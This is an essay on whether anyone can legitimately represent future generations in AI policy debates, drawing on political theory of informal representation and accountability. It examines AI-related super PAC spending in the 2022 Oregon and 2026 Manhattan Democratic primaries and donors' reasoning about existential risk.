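Montanaro's test distinguishes the people who authorize a representative from the people affected, who are often not the same. An aid charity may depend on donors in London while farmers in Malawi live with its decisions, in which case its constituency is the wrong people. Someone who speaks for people living in 2100 is in this position almost by definition, because only people alive now can join, complain or leave, and nearly everyone affected has yet to be born.

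All three witnesses fail the strict test, to different degrees. The non-profit's four donors can close it by withdrawing their money. The company answers to shareholders and, less directly, to customers. The youth organisation comes closest to passing, because its members can vote out the board and some of them will be alive in 2100. But if a quarter of its 40,000 members live that long, they will be 10,000 very old people among billions. The organisation has a good claim to represent its members' interest in their own old age, but by this test it has hardly any claim to represent a child born in 2095.

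A weaker form of the test is still useful. The committee can ask each witness who could dismiss her, and whether those people might benefit from a decision that harmed people in 2100. The company's shareholders plainly might, if profits came early and the damage came late. The youth organisation's members might too, if they wanted jobs protected at the cost of slower medical research. The non-profit's donors may have no money at stake, but they may have a strong opinion about the future that few others share.

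So Montanaro's test can't show that anybody democratically represents the unborn, and someone who thinks it is the right test should conclude that nobody does.

### Salkin's duties

Salkin asks what informal representatives owe to the oppressed and marginalized groups they speak for. It is debatable whether future generations are such a group. They have no power over decisions that affect them, but nobody has forced them out of politics, and they may be much richer than their ancestors. Her work is still relevant because the duties she describes arise when a powerful and mostly unchecked person speaks for people who are vulnerable to what that person says. Future generations are at least as dependent on their spokespeople as any other group, because they don't exist yet.

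Salkin starts from the principles that everyone must avoid contributing to other people's oppression or marginalization and must work to end it. For informal representatives, these principles become two sets of duties. "Democracy within" requires them to consult the people they represent, welcome their criticism and be open with them about what they are doing. "Justice without" requires them to use their platform to fight the injustices those people face. When the two conflict, as when a leader thinks she can get a good settlement but her members have not agreed to it, Salkin holds that democracy within should normally take priority.

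The non-profit cannot consult people in 2100, but it could publish the forecasts behind its testimony and the names of its donors, and invite criticism from people who have no reason to flatter it. However, it can carry out these duties only towards living people. Salkin ranks democracy within first because it stops a representative from pursuing a group's good without regard for the group's views. That ranking loses its purpose if the group can never disagree, because nothing then stops the representative from acting on their own idea of justice.

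Salkin's list of ways spokespeople go wrong applies much better to future people. One is being "concessive", her term for asking for so little that the audience won't later consider more. Suppose the non-profit endorses the FRONTIER Act as the protection future generations need. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a gradual transfer of power that kills nobody and damages no property. Legislators could reasonably tell the next campaigner that future generations' advocates were already satisfied.

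A representative can also commit people to something they haven't agreed to. During the Montgomery boycott, King took a list of requests to a closed-door meeting, and the city and the bus company had reason to think that the boycotters would keep to any deal he made. He had the authority to make one only if the boycotters had given it to him. If the AI company's witness tells the committee that people in 2100 would accept a 1% risk of disaster in exchange for a cure for dementia, he is offering consent that nobody gave him.

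The most common fault is probably homogenizing, or speaking as though everyone in a group agreed. All three witnesses do this, and it is the easiest fault to correct. The youth organisation could say that people in 2100 will disagree about whether machines should teach their children, and that this is why it wants the decision left to them.

### Byskov and Hyams on hypothetical acceptance

Byskov and Hyams, in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, agree with Saward that a representative normally needs the acceptance of the people she represents. Future generations can't give it, so Byskov and Hyams propose instead that a legitimate representative must be willing and able to represent them in a way we can reasonably expect they would approve of if they could.

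Self-appointed representatives defend their role by comparing it to medicine. When a patient is unconscious, a close relative may consent to an operation, but must go by what the patient would have wanted, not by their own preference. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but nobody can know a person who will be born in 2080 the way a relative knows a patient. The relative has known the patient for years, and may remember her saying that she never wanted to be on a ventilator.

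Byskov and Hyams also discuss an objection that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made to John Rawls. Dworkin argued that if an arrangement is so fair that any disinterested person would agree to it, then its fairness is the argument for it, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. Byskov and Hyams don't take a side, but they say that if Dworkin is right, their criterion amounts to requiring that a representative aim to consider future people's interests fairly. That wording seems better for people in 2100, because our only evidence about what they would accept is our beliefs about what would be fair to them.

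Under either form, any of the three witnesses could claim that people in 2100 would approve of her. Byskov and Hyams recognize this problem and derive two criteria that are easier to check.

The epistemic criterion concerns knowledge and experience. To represent future generations on climate policy, a person must to a reasonable degree have lived with the adverse effects of climate change, or with the hazards it is likely to make worse. Advisers can supply the science more easily than the knowledge of what it is like when a well runs dry.

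The motivational criterion requires representatives to be motivated enough to represent future people's likely preferences, needs, values and interests fairly against those of the living. Because people can fake this motivation to gain status or power, Byskov and Hyams would rely on psychological research rather than what candidates say about themselves. Research associated with Daniel Batson suggests that people help those for whom they feel empathy, and studies suggest that similar experiences often produce empathy. The second criterion therefore tends to favour the same people as the first. Byskov and Hyams conclude that the best representatives are people from communities that already suffer from climate change.

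One objection is that such people need help now. A flooded town may want a sea wall paid for with debt that later generations would have to repay. Byskov and Hyams reply that policies for present victims often help future ones, since reducing inequality makes people better able to adapt, an effect that may last for decades. This works only where the interests of the two groups coincide, the same limit that applied to Campos's argument about children. Byskov and Hyams also expect victims to feel for those who will suffer as they have. That requires empathy with people who do not exist yet, but the studies they cite on shared experience, two of them about empathy with rape victims, concern people who already exist.

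They handle two other objections more convincingly. The first is that their representatives would neglect the living. They answer that the institution can provide the balance by giving the living their own representatives and making the two sides compromise, so the representatives themselves needn't be balanced. The second is that countries that have suffered little so far would have to bring in representatives from elsewhere. They answer that each country could choose from its own worst-hit residents, such as survivors of the floods in Germany or the wildfires on the American West Coast, while international bodies could give more weight to the worst-hit places in the world.

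### Who has lived in an AI future?

Byskov and Hyams write only about climate, and they prefer different representatives for different issues. Under their epistemic criterion, the representatives for AI would be people who have already experienced the effects AI will have on people in 2100.

Climate scientists can roughly predict the harms of climate change, such as more heat, more floods and, in some places, more disease. There is no equivalent forecast for AI, so the choice of representatives depends on which danger matters most. If the main danger is permanent surveillance, the best representatives may be people who grew up under a secret police. If it is careless automation, they may be people who lost their benefits because a computer wrongly flagged them for fraud. If it is excessive caution, patients with untreatable diseases have the relevant experience, because delay would leave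 more people in their situation. If it is human extinction, nobody has the relevant experience or ever will.

Choosing whose experience counts therefore means choosing a forecast first, and the witnesses disagree about the forecast. The company would nominate the patients, and the non-profit would probably nominate the people who had lived under surveillance, because each side would pick representatives who fit its own prediction. In the climate case, by contrast, people can start from the science and use it to identify the representatives.

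A mixed panel would reduce this problem. Byskov and Hyams similarly suggest that if a single body has to represent future generations on every issue, its members could be familiar with different ones. A committee that heard from patients, displaced workers and refugees from police states would not have to assume one particular future. It would still miss anything really new about life in 2100, such as growing up with machines that have always been cleverer than one's parents.

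For the most extreme risks, lived experience may also be the wrong qualification. An earthquake survivor knows what an earthquake is like, but a town deciding where to build a hospital should ask a seismologist. Whether an AI system could escape its developer's control is likewise largely a technical question, so expertise deserves more weight here than Byskov and Hyams give it in climate planning.

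None of the three witnesses clearly meets both criteria. The company's engineers arguably have the most relevant experience, because they work all day with the most capable systems and may already live more like people in 2100 than the rest of us do. But they do badly on motivation, because they also have the clearest financial reason to see the future in a certain way. The non-profit's staff may be sincere and technically competent, but Byskov and Hyams warn against taking sincerity on trust, and the staff have no shared experience that would stand in for it. The youth organisation's members have used AI since childhood, which prepares them somewhat to speak about schools but not about extinction.

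### Accountability without the represented

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, say that accountability exists when some people have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they haven't. Two rival models differ on who has that right. The participation model gives it to the people affected by a decision, and the delegation model gives it to the people who handed over the power. Grant and Keohane use this distinction to explain why the World Bank and its critics talk past each other. Bank officials answer to the governments that set the bank up, and think campaigners answer to nobody. Campaigners think the bank should answer to the poor people its projects affect.

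A similar dispute could easily arise at the hearing. The company would say it answers to its shareholders and regulators, and the non-profit would reply that these are not the people whose lives are at stake. Both would be right, but the non-profit doesn't answer to those people either. People in 2100 can't take part, and they haven't authorized anyone to speak for them.

Future people can at least receive the one-way explanation that Mansbridge counts as a form of accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also describes a deliberative form, in which both sides ask and answer questions. This requires living questioners, who could ask each witness what she predicts, why she thinks people in 2100 would care about it, who pays her, and what evidence would change her mind. Putting the answers on the public record would serve both living and future people.

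Grant and Keohane also list seven mechanisms that already restrain powerful organizations in world politics, where there is no global electorate. All seven could apply in some form to the three claimants.

| Mechanism | AI-safety non-profit | AI company | Youth organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: superiors discipline subordinates | The director can dismiss the witness | The chief executive can dismiss the witness | The board can replace its spokesperson |
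| Supervisory: one organization oversees another | A charity regulator | A safety regulator, if the law creates one | A national federation, if it belongs to one |
| Fiscal: funders demand reports or withhold money | Very strong, with only four donors | Agencies that fund its research | Bodies that give it grants |
| Legal: courts apply the law | Laws on fraud and charities | Laws on fraud, securities and product safety | Laws on fraud and charities |
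| Market: investors and consumers go elsewhere | Donors choose a rival group | Shareholders sell, customers switch | Members let their subscriptions lapse |
| Peer: similar organizations judge its work | Other campaigners and researchers stop relying on it | Other developers refuse to work with it | Other youth groups refuse joint campaigns |
| Public reputation: the wider public thinks less of it | The press ignores its warnings | Politicians and staff stop trusting it | Schools and the press stop inviting it |

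Living people operate every one of these mechanisms. Those that depend on money may make things worse for people in 2100, because they encourage each claimant to favour whoever funds it. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm benefits at the expense of outsiders. They also note that few campaign groups have clear procedures for answering to anyone except contributors and members. They report a 2003 One World Trust assessment of seven non-governmental organizations, six firms and five intergovernmental bodies, which found no significant difference in overall accountability between the three types, though the sample was small.

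Criticism by peers looks more promising, because a rival has a reason to find mistakes that a donor or shareholder would rather ignore. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned to stop Shell from disposing of its Brent Spar installation in the North Sea, alleging that the installation held 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation. Greenpeace then had to admit that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's original figures.

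The case is encouraging, but it concerned a quantity of oil that somebody could check, and nobody can yet check claims about 2100. Peers can check some of what the witnesses say, such as whether a model behaved as the company reported or whether the non-profit quoted a study correctly. They can also score short-term predictions. The committee might record what each witness expects AI systems to do within three years, then invite everyone back. Witnesses who were badly wrong about 2030 would deserve less trust about 2100, and those who were right would deserve somewhat more, although forecasting AI three years ahead is a different skill from knowing what people will want in seventy years.

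Grant and Keohane point out that accountability always comes after an action, whereas checks and balances, such as a president's veto, can prevent it. Fear of later punishment can deter people in advance, but a witness who misleads a committee about 2100 has no reason to fear what people will think of her then. If the committee's mistake leads to lock-in or extinction, there may be nobody able to hold anyone to account. The power to delay or block an irreversible decision is therefore worth more than later criticism.

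How much this should worry us depends on how much power the claimants have. Grant and Keohane think the lack of formal accountability is less dangerous in campaign groups than in states, because campaign groups can't coerce anyone and depend on their reputations, but they expect it to become more serious as such groups grow stronger. The three witnesses can only try to persuade a committee, whose members can ignore them and still have to answer to voters. A group that also spends millions of dollars to influence who sits on that committee has much more power over people alive today, without any more authority to speak for people in 2100.

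## The Oregon primary of 2022 and the New York primary of 2026

Donors who fear catastrophe have twice put millions of dollars behind a candidate in a Democratic primary for the US House, and both candidates lost. In Oregon in 2022, most of the money came from one cryptocurrency billionaire, and the candidate talked mainly about pandemics. In Manhattan in 2026, the candidate had already written a state law on AI, and investors in AI companies paid for a large campaign against him.

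### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Oregon's 6th district was new in 2022, so it had no incumbent. Carrick Flynn, who ran in the primary, had grown up in the state and had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. He had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* describes him as the first political candidate from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

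A super PAC that Sam Bankman-Fried had set up spent about $11 million supporting Flynn. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he was making money to give it away. (FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.) People in the movement also gave to Flynn directly, some the legal maximum of $2,900.

The money made local people suspicious. Few of them had met Flynn or heard of him, but his advertisements were all over television, and some concluded that he was working for outside financial interests. One constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds" in a local paper, and another thought he was a Russian bot. His platform emphasized economic growth and preparing for pandemics and other disasters, while the leading candidate promised stronger gun laws and better protection for workers. According to MIT Technology Review, many Oregonians found Flynn's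 priorities far-fetched, even though they were living through a pandemic.

Other outside groups also spent money on the race. House Majority PAC, which is close to the House Democratic leadership, pledged about $1 million for Flynn. The campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus then prepared to spend a similar amount supporting his main rival, the state legislator Andrea Salinas.

Salinas won the primary and then the seat in November. Flynn donated the maximum to her campaign and urged his followers to do the same. One of her supporters complained that answering his advertisements had used up money she needed against the Republican. It is hard to tell whether the $11 million helped Flynn or hurt him. A newcomer with no money would probably have finished well behind, but the spending also became the main thing voters knew about him.

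### Where Alex Bores's money came from

New York's 12th congressional district covers the middle of Manhattan and has the highest income per person of any district in the country. In October 2025, Alex Bores entered the race to replace its long-serving congressman, Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Bores was a state assemblyman with a computer science degree who had worked for the data company Palantir. He co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety precautions and report serious incidents.

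By the start of 2026 Bores had raised $2.2 million, more than anyone else in the race. In February, City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores' donations come from NY-12* reported that 12% of the money came from the district and about a quarter from New York State. Almost half came from California, including 17% from Berkeley, a city of about 122,000 people. City & State attributed the pattern to his background in technology and to West Coast networks such as effective altruism.

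Bores got 16% of his money from Manhattan, which is larger than the district. His rivals relied much more on local donors. Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman and Nadler's choice as successor, got 68% of his money from Manhattan. Erik Bottcher, a city councilman who had left the race in December, got 62% there, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, got 41%.

A candidate's local share can be low because he has few local donors or because he has many elsewhere. Bores's 12% came to more than $260,000, which City & State called in line with his top competitors. If he had raised the same amount locally but only $1.1 million overall, Schlossberg's total, his local share would have been 24%. Lasher, however, had raised about $950,000 from Manhattan, 68% of his $1.4 million total, compared with roughly $350,000 for Bores.

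About 80% of House campaign money came from outside the candidate's district in 2020, so Bores's reliance on outside money was also less unusual than the headline made it seem. It was more unusual for the money to be concentrated in one distant city. His spokeswoman said that he was raising money from ordinary Americans wherever he could, because "the worst people in America" were spending $10 million against him. Lasher's campaign manager conceded that her side would get crushed in Berkeley.

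Employees of AI companies gave to Bores too. By early June, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*, he had received 56 contributions worth $186,000 from people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had also received 21 worth $57,500 from people at OpenAI, even though OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the campaign against him.

### The super PACs

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The network named Bores as its first target in November 2025 and promised to spend at least $10 million against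 him.

An early advertisement argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a chaotic patchwork of state rules and crush innovation. Other advertisements criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir, although Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the company, is one of the network's donors. Leading the Future had opposed the original version of the RAISE Act but accepted the weaker version the governor signed.

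The Public First network exists to counter Leading the Future. It supports stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws until there is an adequate federal one. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, runs it. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, Public First Action, in February 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million.

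The largest sums in the race were as follows.

| Committee | Purpose | Amount | Main known funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | $8.16 million | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | $15.03 million | Public First's own organizations, which Anthropic partly funds |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | about $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor |
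| Dream NYC | For Bores | $0.58 million by 4 June | Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic, who gave $290,000 |
| A super PAC for Lasher | For Lasher | about $10 million | Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor |

News reports gave different totals for the AI groups' spending, mostly because they counted different committees. The $8.16 million in Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) covers nearly all the spending against Bores, and other reports round it to $8 million or $8.1 million. For the other side, Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026) gives about $15 million, which matches the figure for the Public First network alone in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). Adding Larsen's committee brings the total to about $18 million, the figure in City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Adding Dream NYC and a small group called Guardrails Alliance brings it to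 about $19 million, the figure in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, which leaves about $13 million in his favour. This lower figure is harder to explain, though totals from the filings can differ because committees often report an advertisement first as an estimate and later at its final cost. By any of these counts, the AI groups spent considerably more to elect Bores than to defeat him.

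By early June, Public First's committee had spent only about $3 million of its $15 million on Bores. It spent the remaining roughly $12 million in the last three weeks. The two sides had been fairly evenly matched before then.

Schlossberg told Bores that he was in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic. This simplifies both sides. OpenAI's president and investors funded Leading the Future, but the company is not among its main donors. Carson objected to the idea that Public First was an Anthropic tool and said it had raised $30 million from non-governmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. "It's two philosophical movements fighting it out," he said in *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said that Anthropic, its investors and "dark-money groups" were spending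 millions to send Bores to Congress.

Vlasto had a point about disclosure. Public First's own organizations supplied about $19.5 million of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised by the end of September, and the public can't trace most of that to named people. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave the non-profit millions on condition that none of it went to elections. But a gift that pays for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigning. Leading the Future names its main donors, but its affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors.

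### The result in Manhattan

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second with 35% and Schlossberg third with 11%. The district has more than six times as many Democrats as Republicans, so the primary largely decided who would represent it. Outside groups of all kinds had spent over $39 million, according to *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026).

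The winner, Lasher, also supported AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, backed a moratorium on building data centres and campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs or the environment. A week earlier, Carson had said that his group wanted Bores but was comfortable with Lasher and would "win either way".

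Leading the Future therefore helped to defeat a co-author of the RAISE Act, but one of the Act's co-sponsors won the race. The group's attacks may not have contributed much to Bores's defeat. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Calvin has an obvious interest in this explanation, and $19 million of favourable advertising must also have helped Bores. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI, including Bloomberg's money and endorsements from Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul.

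The voters were probably less interested in AI than the donors were. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 American voters in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. People in this district, though, had heard far more about AI than most Americans.

### What the donors said they were doing

Eric Neyman, who writes about political giving for people worried about AI, explained his reasoning in the most detail. On the day Bores entered the race, Neyman wrote that he planned to give the legal maximum of $7,000. He thought Bores had a 20% chance of winning. By April 2026 he had raised his estimate to 30%, partly because the attacks had brought Bores good publicity.

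Neyman then estimated how much one contribution would matter. In October he put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at about 1.6%. An extra 1,000 votes would therefore have a 1.6% chance of changing the result, and an extra five votes about 0.008%. By April, he estimated that $3,500 would buy five votes, or $700 a vote. Because a close finish now looked more likely, he thought those five votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points.

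This was much lower than his first estimate. In October he had thought that $85,000 given on launch day would raise Bores's chances by a full percentage point, so $3,500 would have raised them by about 0.04 percentage points. Early money persuades unions and politicians that a candidate is worth endorsing, but by April it was mostly too late for that. Bores had also raised more than Neyman expected, and outside groups were spending so much that each additional advertisement mattered less.

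Neyman thought a 0.01% chance was worth caring about because the stakes were enormous. He guessed that electing Bores would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, by about 1 in 5,000. Multiplying that by 0.01% gives a reduction of 1 in 50 million for $3,500. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion or so people now alive, the contribution would save about 160 lives on average.

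Neyman made clear that these numbers are mostly guesses. He had no good source for the cost of a vote and based his estimate partly on conversations with people he trusted. The 1 in 5,000 figure is even less certain, since it depends on how dangerous AI is and how much one new member of Congress could do about it. The reasoning is still interesting because it doesn't depend on future generations. Neyman said the donation compared very favourably with giving to causes other than AI safety "even without taking into account future lives".

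Another donor, who lived outside the district and had given the legal maximum, made a similar case in *Consider supporting Alex Bores*. The donor put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around one in fifty, and also warned of governments using AI to find dissidents and of terrorists using it to make biological weapons. But the donor spent much of the essay arguing that if the industry could destroy Bores, other politicians would be afraid to regulate AI.

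The committees said much the same about precedent. A spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy PAC told The New Republic (*The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*) that candidates who champion AI safeguards shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech. Larsen said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. Leading the Future justified its spending by citing the benefits of AI and the danger of China overtaking the United States. It says in its mission statement, quoted in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), that it opposes policies that "make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world".

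Bores talked mainly about living people. In *Alex Bores*, an article for The Nation a week before the vote, Bores (2026) wrote about jobs, the environment, the brains of today's children, and whether the American people would get any say over AI. His law addressed catastrophic risks, but he presented it as the kind of ordinary transparency that most industries accept.

None of these donors, committees or candidates claimed in these statements to speak for future generations. They warned of catastrophe, defended an ally or promised benefits. Bankman-Fried came closest when he explained his giving in 2022 by saying, "There are trillions of people who have not yet been born." He was giving a reason to care about those people, but he did not say that he or Flynn represented them.

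### The general election of November 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, most of it before the autumn. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). By then, data centres and the threat to jobs had made the industry unpopular, and candidates in close races had good reason not to want its help.

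In South Carolina's Senate race, two super PACs from the Leading the Future network spent $4.8 million to support the Republican Darline Graham, the most they spent on any competitive general election. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. In Montana's 1st district, the network spent $590,000 to support Aaron Flint, another Republican, who conceded to his Democratic opponent.

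Public First's record was also mixed. It spent about $274,000 supporting the Republican senator Pete Ricketts in Nebraska, who kept his seat. In Florida's 25th district, it spent $857,000 supporting the Republican Scott Singer, who lost by five points to the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz. Leading the Future spent about $260,000 supporting Moskowitz.

Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, but Democrats did well nationwide that night, so these results are weak evidence about AI or the money behind it.

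## Whether donors who fear AI catastrophe represent future generations

None of the donors in the New York race said that they represented future generations. Someone could still argue that the donors who feared a catastrophe did so, whether or not they used the word:

1. Decisions about AI gravely affect people who are not yet born.
2. Those people have no voice in the decisions.
3. When people have no voice, others may press their interests for them.
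4. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe press future people's interests faithfully.
5. Paying for campaigns in districts where one cannot vote is an acceptable way to press them.

So donors who fear an AI catastrophe represent future generations.

Philosophers dispute the first three premises, partly because of the non-identity problem. Even if all three are true, the argument doesn't show that pressing people's interests amounts to representing them. A defender has to add the premise that anyone who presses voiceless people's interests faithfully and by acceptable means thereby represents them. Without this premise, even a complete defence of premises 4 and 5 would show only that the donors are good advocates.

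### Rival claims to the same people

Donors who want faster AI can also say they are faithful to future people. They can point to cures and to economic growth that would make people in 2100 richer, and they can even argue that faster AI would help humanity survive.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, gives researchers more time to make it safe. But superintelligence could also reduce most other threats to humanity, such as engineered diseases, so a delay leaves people exposed to those threats for longer. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with the other dangers, and to raise it if the danger from AI is low.

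Suppose, with invented numbers, that other threats have a 0.2% chance of ending civilization each year until superintelligence arrives and removes them, and that delaying superintelligence by ten years would cut the risk from AI by two-fifths. If the risk from AI is 10% without a delay, waiting lowers the total risk to about 7.9%. If it is 2%, waiting raises the total risk to about 3.2%. Two donors could care equally about people in 2150, accept the same reasoning, and fund opposing candidates because one puts the risk from AI at 10% and the other at 2%.

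Some arguments for speed are about people alive now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He considers only the interests of existing people, who will all die eventually if medicine doesn't improve. Suppose a 45-year-old expects to live 40 more years without superintelligence, and would live 400 more if it went well. Her life expectancy is higher if it is built than if it never is, as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 90%. Someone who cared only about people in 2150 would see the choice very differently, because a ten-year delay might deprive them of some progress, whereas a catastrophe could mean that they never live at all. According to a note on the forum version of the paper, a full answer would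 also have to consider the impersonal aim of minimizing existential risk.

Donors who fear catastrophe have a good reply to their rivals, since much of the case for developing AI quickly depends on the interests of people alive today. However, the reply counts the loss of lives that would never begin, and a donor cannot represent people who never exist.

Living people also disagree about the surgery. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, writing at 58, discusses his own chances of reaching 65 but calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He makes the same criticism of a paper by Dario Amodei, who donated to the network that backed Bores, so the two sides in New York did not divide neatly over whether AI should come sooner or later.

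Rivalry between claimants doesn't prove that they are all wrong. Two unions can both claim to speak for nurses while disagreeing about a pay offer, but nurses can vote to settle the matter and people living in 2150 can't vote now. If "faithfully" means that a donor is right about what future people need, no one can establish which side in New York qualified, if either did. If it means only that a donor makes an honest effort to work out what they need, donors on both sides could qualify. The argument would then count people who spent millions of dollars trying to defeat each other as representatives of future generations, which its defenders probably didn't intend.

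### Motives and mistakes

It is harder to believe that a donor is making an honest effort when she stands to profit from the result. Blogger Ozy Brennan's *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* compares Marc Andreessen to a fossil-fuel executive advising on climate policy, since an investor in AI has no incentive to admit risks that might cut his profits. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the network Leading the Future made the opposite accusation, contending that Bores was the only candidate who was "bought and paid for". Chris Larsen, who paid for much of the advertising for Bores, is an investor in Anthropic. A safety law would impose costs on Anthropic too, but a company can gain from a rule that costs its competitors more.

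A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. People also invest in what they already believe in. Andreessen may sincerely think that AI will do enormous good for later generations, and Larsen may have chosen Anthropic because he liked its position on safety.

Many smaller donors have no obvious commercial motive. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, explains in *Coming Around To Political Donations* (2026) why he plans to make political donations his main form of giving. He used to fund work against global poverty, and finds it "kind of depressing" to have moved further from helping the world's poorest people. He gives to candidates anyway, with no obvious personal gain, because he thinks the money will do the most good there.

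Donors can be sincere and still be biased. A commenter on Kaufman's essay wrote that people throughout history have believed the best thing they could do for the world was to put their own group in power. Kaufman replied that he gives to members of both parties who he thinks will reduce the risks from AI and engineered diseases. His reply largely answers a charge of party loyalty, but it is weaker against the worry that donors who read the same forums and take advice from the same few people will make the same mistakes.

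If donors who fear AI catastrophe represent future generations, nobody can dismiss them from that role. Voters can remove a member of Congress who misjudges AI, but not the donors who paid for her advertisements, and people born in 2090 can remove neither. Donors can correct one another. After Flynn's defeat, Kaufman decided to look for candidates who had already won a local election, as Bores had. But donors can learn from a lost election only which candidates can win, not whether those candidates' policies would have helped anyone in 2090.

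Another commenter, Ian Turner, doubted that outsiders can even judge the people who recommend candidates. He trusts GiveWell, which recommends charities, because it publishes its reasoning and he has checked parts of it. But in politics, he wrote, much of the most important information is private, and an adviser who reveals it helps the other side. Kaufman replied that evaluating any donation is hard and that political advisers can still study past campaigns and question candidates.

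Rachel Shu, who had written the 2021 post that first made Kaufman consider political giving, then said she had published it "as part of a coordinated political strategy" to prepare readers for a later appeal on Flynn's behalf. She deserves credit for disclosing this, but Kaufman had already given to Flynn by then.

Premise 4 is therefore true of many donors if it requires only sincerity. But these donors cannot show that they are right about future people, who cannot hold them accountable if they are wrong.

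### The comparison with abortion donors

A donor who gave the maximum $2,900 to a congressional candidate during the 2022 campaign considered premise 5 in *US Citizens*. The law allows gifts from outside a district, campaigns disclose them, and many candidates rely on them. The donor thought it would be acceptable for people on either side of the abortion debate to fund candidates outside their districts. If so, it is also acceptable for people worried about AI.

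This parity defence works well against people who object only when the subject is AI. It is less persuasive to those who object to all out-of-district money, as Justice Stevens did, because they can condemn both kinds of donor. The donor could reply that people who stop giving on principle leave elections to those who keep giving. That is a fair defence of giving under the present rules, but it doesn't justify the rules.

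The comparison also undermines donors' claim to represent future generations. Opponents of abortion often say that they act for those who cannot speak for themselves. Most people, including many who disagree with them about abortion, accept their right to fund candidates on that basis, but their donations don't make them anyone's official representatives. A donor who acts for people in 2090 has the same right to give and no greater standing as a representative.

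Most voters had opinions about abortion before they saw any advertisements about it. Far fewer have firm views on AI rules, so donors who pay for advertisements can do more to shape what voters think the issue is. The same advertisements may also inform voters about something that might affect their lives.

*US Citizens* supports only candidates who plan to do right by the people of their district, a condition that many defences of outside money omit. It predicts little conflict between this and concern about AI, since surviving the next century is in voters' interest too. But a member who spends time on AI will have less for other work, and residents who want help with a housing agency or a lost pension cheque have no other member of the House to turn to.

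### Lechterman on wealth and political argument

The political philosopher Theodore Lechterman raises a more fundamental objection in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (2020), which is about global poverty, not AI. Critics had told effective altruists to reform the institutions that keep countries poor instead of buying malaria nets. Lechterman largely agreed with the critics about charity, but warned that moving the money into politics would create other problems.

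Lechterman starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about which reforms are good. Effective altruists are often richer than their opponents, so they can publicize their views until nobody hears the other side. Lechterman thinks this is unfair even when their intentions are good. Following the philosopher Daniel Viehoff, he holds that treating people as equals in an argument means setting aside advantages that have nothing to do with who is right. It would be wrong to shout down a neighbour at a town meeting because one has a louder voice, or to claim the last word in a marriage because one earns more. Someone who uses wealth to win a political argument treats opponents as obstacles instead of reasoning with them.

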